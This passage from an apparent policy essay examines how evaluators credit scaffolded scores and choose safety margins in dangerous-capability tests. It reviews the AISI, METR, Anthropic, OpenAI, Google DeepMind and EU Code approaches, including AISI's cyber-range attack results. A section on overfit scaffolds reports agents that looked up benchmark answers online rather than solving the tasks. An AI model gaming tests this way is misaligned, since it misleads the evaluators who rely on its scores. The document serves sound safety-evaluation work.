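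| Credited score | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Common scaffold | How does this model compare with others? | 42 |
| Best available scaffold | What can people do with it today? | 57 |
| Best available scaffold plus a margin | What might people do with it before the next test? | 65 |

Only the last rule puts the model over the threshold. The common scaffold is still the right choice for comparing models, but such comparisons are uncommon. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) looked for earlier results on their nine benchmarks and found only two on which anyone had tested four or more of their models in the same scaffold.

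The best-scaffold score is more relevant to present risk, since an attacker can use any scaffold. But it is only a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone may already have a better scaffold or may soon build one.

### METR's safety margin and the safety buffer

METR recommended a safety margin in an example protocol for testing dangerous capabilities, and used experiments with GPT-4 in 2024 to try to estimate how large the margin should be. The margin covers improvements that the developer may make to the model before the next round of tests, as well as improvements that malicious or reckless outsiders may make, especially if they steal the weights.

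These could require very different margins, since OpenAI's post-training improved GPT-4 about three times as much as METR's scaffold work did. A developer would normally have done most of that training before the first test, though. METR's gain of 8 points is also uncertain, and the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points if the errors in the two scores were independent. Someone who stole the weights could add both better scaffolds and full fine-tuning.

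METR also warned that its tasks didn't focus on dangerous skills. OpenAI had probably worked more on ordinary assistance than on skills such as hacking, so outsiders might find easier gains there. The 8 points are therefore a weak guide to how much margin evaluators should allow for a dangerous skill.

The safety buffer that Davidson and colleagues proposed works in a similar way. Because enhancements cost little, developers would activate protective measures at capability levels below those they currently consider hazardous. Davidson and colleagues put the compute for training GPT-4 at about $50 million, so fine-tuning with 1% of that compute would cost $500,000, and with 0.01% only $5,000.

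An enhancement can make a model more capable in general, for example by turning it into an agent that can do many things, including write phishing emails. It can also add one narrow ability, such as operating laboratory robots that synthesize chemicals. A buffer based on general benchmarks could easily miss a narrow enhancement like this.

### Acting at 45 when the danger is at 60

Both proposals lead to the same calculation when evaluators have only a simple-scaffold score:

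action point = danger threshold − expected gain from better elicitation

If the danger threshold is 60 and the expected elicitation gap is 15 points, the action point is 60 − 15 = 45. A model that scores 45 or more in the simple scaffold gets the stronger safeguards. A model that scores 40 does not, because the evaluators expect it to reach only 55 with the best elicitation.

If the real gain is 30 points, a model that scores 40 in the simple scaffold can reach 70. The action point should have been 30 instead of 45, and every model that scores between the two is dangerous but goes without the safeguards. If successive models score 25, 35 and 45, the developer acts on the third, one generation late, because the second could already reach 65.

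Choosing an action point of 30 from the start would have avoided this. But if the real gain turned out to be 15 after all, every model scoring between 30 and 45 would get unnecessary safeguards, which might include refusing legitimate work by security researchers or delaying a release. The margin therefore depends on the size of the elicitation gap, which has ranged from almost nothing to more than 25 points in recent studies, and on how a developer weighs the harm from unnecessary safeguards against the harm from a missed danger.

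The formula also assumes that all models gain about the same number of points. In practice the gain varies with the model and the task, so evaluators should measure it on the model they are testing whenever they can.

### AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens

AISI's tests of hacking skills show the advantages and drawbacks of using a common set-up. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates each model's time horizon, as METR does for software tasks, but at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. The tasks involve finding and exploiting security weaknesses in self-contained systems. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' time estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

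AISI gives every model a simple scaffold and at most 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time. It acknowledges that these limits understate what the models can do. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from the eight months estimated in November 2025. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends.

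The limit also keeps the test from becoming too easy. Without it, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, estimated at eight hours or more, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

For a more realistic test, AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated company networks in which the model starts with some access and has to carry out a long attack. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens on these ranges, 40 times the limit on the shorter tasks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second range, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. AISI concluded that performance would probably keep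 improving beyond 100 million tokens. The networks had no active defenders, so these results don't show that the models could attack a well-protected company.

Recent models benefit more than older ones from a larger budget. A fixed limit therefore understates the newest models' capabilities the most, and real progress may be faster than the trend under the limit. AISI uses the limited test for comparisons and the ranges to better gauge what is possible. Evaluators who used the limited scores to decide on safeguards would need a margin that grew with each generation.

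### What Anthropic requires

Anthropic's policy has moved from exact numbers to general requirements. The 2023 version called for spending 1% of compute on elicitation and for tests that would give warning while a model still needed six times as much effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) to reach a threshold. Anthropic was to repeat the tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute or every three months of post-training improvements.

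A fourfold rise between tests would leave a factor of 1.5 in a sixfold buffer for better elicitation. Anthropic informally estimates that enhancements improve threefold per year. At that rate, three months of progress would be a factor of 1.3, which is within the remaining margin, but six months would be a factor of 1.7, which exceeds it.

In October 2024 Anthropic extended the three months to six and dropped both the 1% rule and the sixfold buffer. Elicitation now had to match the effort potential attackers would make, and evaluators had to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results. Anthropic said the science of evaluation was not mature enough to set an exact buffer size.

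The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (3.4, 2026) contains no specific rule on scaffolds or elicitation. Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable one. The reports therefore cover older models regularly, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to run those models again in newer scaffolds.

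The policy does limit how much a scaffold can cost and still count towards one threshold. AI systems meet part of the definition of automated research if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A scaffold that did the same work at 20 times the cost would not meet that part.

### What OpenAI requires

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, comes closest to the best-scaffold rule. It calls for testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best scaffolds available at the time and the most capable settings, to approximate what an attacker could get. The first version, from December 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the revised approach combines tests that are easy to run often with rarer, more rigorous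 "deep dives".

The framework also treats the result of "any one-time capability elicitation" as a lower bound, because scaffolds keep improving. That is the reasoning behind a safety margin, but OpenAI doesn't say how large the margin should be, so two evaluators could follow the framework and allow for very different amounts of future progress.

GPT-6 Astra was a test of this approach. On August 7, before the model's release, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) warned that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level for hacking. On September 1, 25 days later and after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that it had. OpenAI describes a model at this level as able, "with the right tools and access", to find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems. The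 threshold therefore applies to a model together with its tools.

These rules may soon change. Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described work on a further framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk.

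### What Google DeepMind requires

Google DeepMind allows for better scaffolds in the tests themselves. The first version of its framework, from May 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The second version, from February 2025, replaced these intervals with an alert threshold and said that evaluators would try to give models appropriate scaffolding, so that the tests covered the systems people were likely to build.

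Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the alert threshold. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes this threshold as slightly below each critical capability level and as a sign that a model may reach that level in the foreseeable future, possibly before the next scheduled assessment. The alert threshold is equivalent to the third crediting rule, since lowering the threshold by 10 points has the same effect as adding 10 points to the score.

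The new version also introduces tracked capability levels, which are easy to confuse with a safety margin. These levels cover harm that is significant but not severe. A model could reach one and stay there, whereas an alert is supposed to mean that severe harm may soon be possible.

Google DeepMind doesn't say how many points or months an alert should allow for. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new version an improvement but objects that it still relies on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability. Reports on individual models can make that judgment easier to check. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a general section on elicitation and further ones for cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

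### What the EU Code requires

The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter, which covers the most capable models, agree to elicit a model's abilities with methods at least as good as the state of the art, including scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and extra inference compute. Their effort must match what likely attackers could do, and the scaffolds and tools must match how people are expected to use the model.

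The Code also requires companies to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for improvements after the assessment and for the possibility that the tests did not bring out the model's full abilities. Companies generally have to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if new tools or more inference compute materially change a model's abilities.

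The size of the margin is unspecified, as it is in the company frameworks. METR (2025) based its template for company frameworks mainly on this chapter, and warned that it does not believe the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

### Too little time to find the best scaffold

Evaluators often have a few weeks to test a model before its release, while users can keep improving a scaffold for as long as the model is available. Anthropic (2026) reports that in the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy, some tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. One round of tests finished three days late because staff wanted to improve their elicitation. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the tests had seriously understated its models' capabilities, but it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months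 to six, partly to avoid rushed elicitation.

A longer interval allows better tests but also gives outsiders more time to improve scaffolds, so the margin should be larger. Developers can also retest a released model when someone publishes a better scaffold. One could appear quickly, since Schema came out in the same month as GPT-5.6 Sol's official ARC-AGI-3 score.

Retesting helps only if the developer can still act on the result. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add safeguards or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall weights once others have downloaded them. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights therefore needs a margin that covers scaffold improvements over the model's whole useful life, which is much harder to estimate than a margin for six months of progress.

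### Scaffolds that nobody publishes

Criminals and intelligence agencies have no reason to share their best scaffolds, and companies often keep theirs private too, so the best public score may be well below the best score achieved privately. Evaluators can give a skilled team the resources of a likely attacker. For example, Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons is based on a hypothetical team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs. Two engineers testing a model over a weekend would learn little about what such a team could do.

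Evaluators can also try several very different scaffolds and record every task that the model solves with any of them, because even with the best scaffold, the model can fail tasks that it solves with another. An average score would hide those successes, yet one genuine success at a dangerous task is enough to show that the model can do it. Neither method can reveal a scaffold built on an idea that the evaluators haven't had, so they still have to leave some margin for private scaffolds.

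### Where the size of a margin comes from

Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer because it couldn't justify the number, and critics can object that any other margin is unjustified too. But using no margin is also a guess, and usually a worse one, because it assumes that nobody will improve on the evaluators' work.

Past progress can provide a rough figure. Suppose a developer wants stronger safeguards before its models can complete hacking tasks that take an expert eight hours, and tests its newest model every six months. If the time horizon doubles every d months, the action point is

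8 hours ÷ 2^(6/d)

In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, which means the developer should act at 4.8 hours. By February 2026, three months of new data had reduced the estimate to 4.7 months and the action point to 3.3 hours, almost a third lower. The next two models then exceeded both trends.

This calculation covers new models as well as better scaffolds, so it is too cautious for a developer concerned only with a model it has already released. It also has the weaknesses of AISI's data, such as including only six tasks of eight hours or more. But other people can check its assumptions and revise the number, which they can't do when a framework requires only an appropriate margin.

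### Scaffolds that fit the test too well

A scaffold can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Kapoor and colleagues excluded one scaffold for customer service tasks because it contained leaked benchmark data. They also found agents that looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the problems. Adding a margin to scores like these would increase the error.

Besides keeping separate tasks for building and testing a scaffold, evaluators can read the records of successful runs. Kapoor and colleagues found the leak by having a language model inspect their records, after they had paid for the runs. They also found that scaffolds can fail silently, making a model look weaker than it is, so unexpected failures need the same attention as successes.

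A scaffold designed for one task can still reveal a real danger, even if it is useless elsewhere, because an attacker who wants to break into one kind of system can design a scaffold for that system. How much the score should count towards the risk depends on how much the builder had to know. The whole score should count if an amateur or another model could write the scaffold, but if only a leading weapons expert could, the model may add little to what that expert could already do.

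### When to test the successor afresh

A developer can use a scaffolded score to assess the danger of its next model as well as its current one. Suppose the current model scores 45 in a simple scaffold and 60 in the best one, with the danger threshold still at 60. If the carry-over ratio is 1, the successor will score 60 in the simple scaffold and may score well above that in a good one. A developer that waits for a simple-scaffold score of 60 will have missed that the current model was already dangerous in the best scaffold.

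The ratio has varied too much to rely on a single figure. On SWE-bench Verified it ranged from 0.14 to 1.46 between successive models, which would put the successor in this example anywhere from 47 to 67 in the simple scaffold. This range is enough reason to prepare safeguards early, since a false alarm would do much less harm than being unprepared. The warning should carry more weight if the scaffold used general methods, did well on new tasks, and mainly supplied working habits that a developer could train into a model, and less weight if it supplied private data or knowledge of the test.

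A low scaffolded score can't clear the successor in the same way. For example, the SWE-bench Verified forecast for Opus 5 predicted no improvement and was more than 8 points too low. New training methods can cause larger errors, as reasoning models did in forecasts made in early 2025. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility of sudden changes with scale as a limitation of its assessment of misaligned models. Releasing a successor without stronger safeguards therefore requires new tests of that successor.

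Even an update to an existing model can be a reason to test again. The version of Mythos Preview that completed both of AISI's ranges was a later checkpoint (a saved stage of training) of a model AISI had already assessed. Google DeepMind's framework, as Rijo describes it, counts checkpoints as the same model if their basic capabilities come from the same original training run. This rule is reasonable for organizing reports, but a developer that tested only models it counted as new could miss an improvement like this one.

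Evaluators should test the new model with the old simple scaffold, so that they can compare the two generations. They should also search again for the best scaffold rather than rely on the predecessor's best. With CORE-Agent, the better of two scaffolds for Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 looked worse than its predecessor, but with Claude Code it showed a large improvement.
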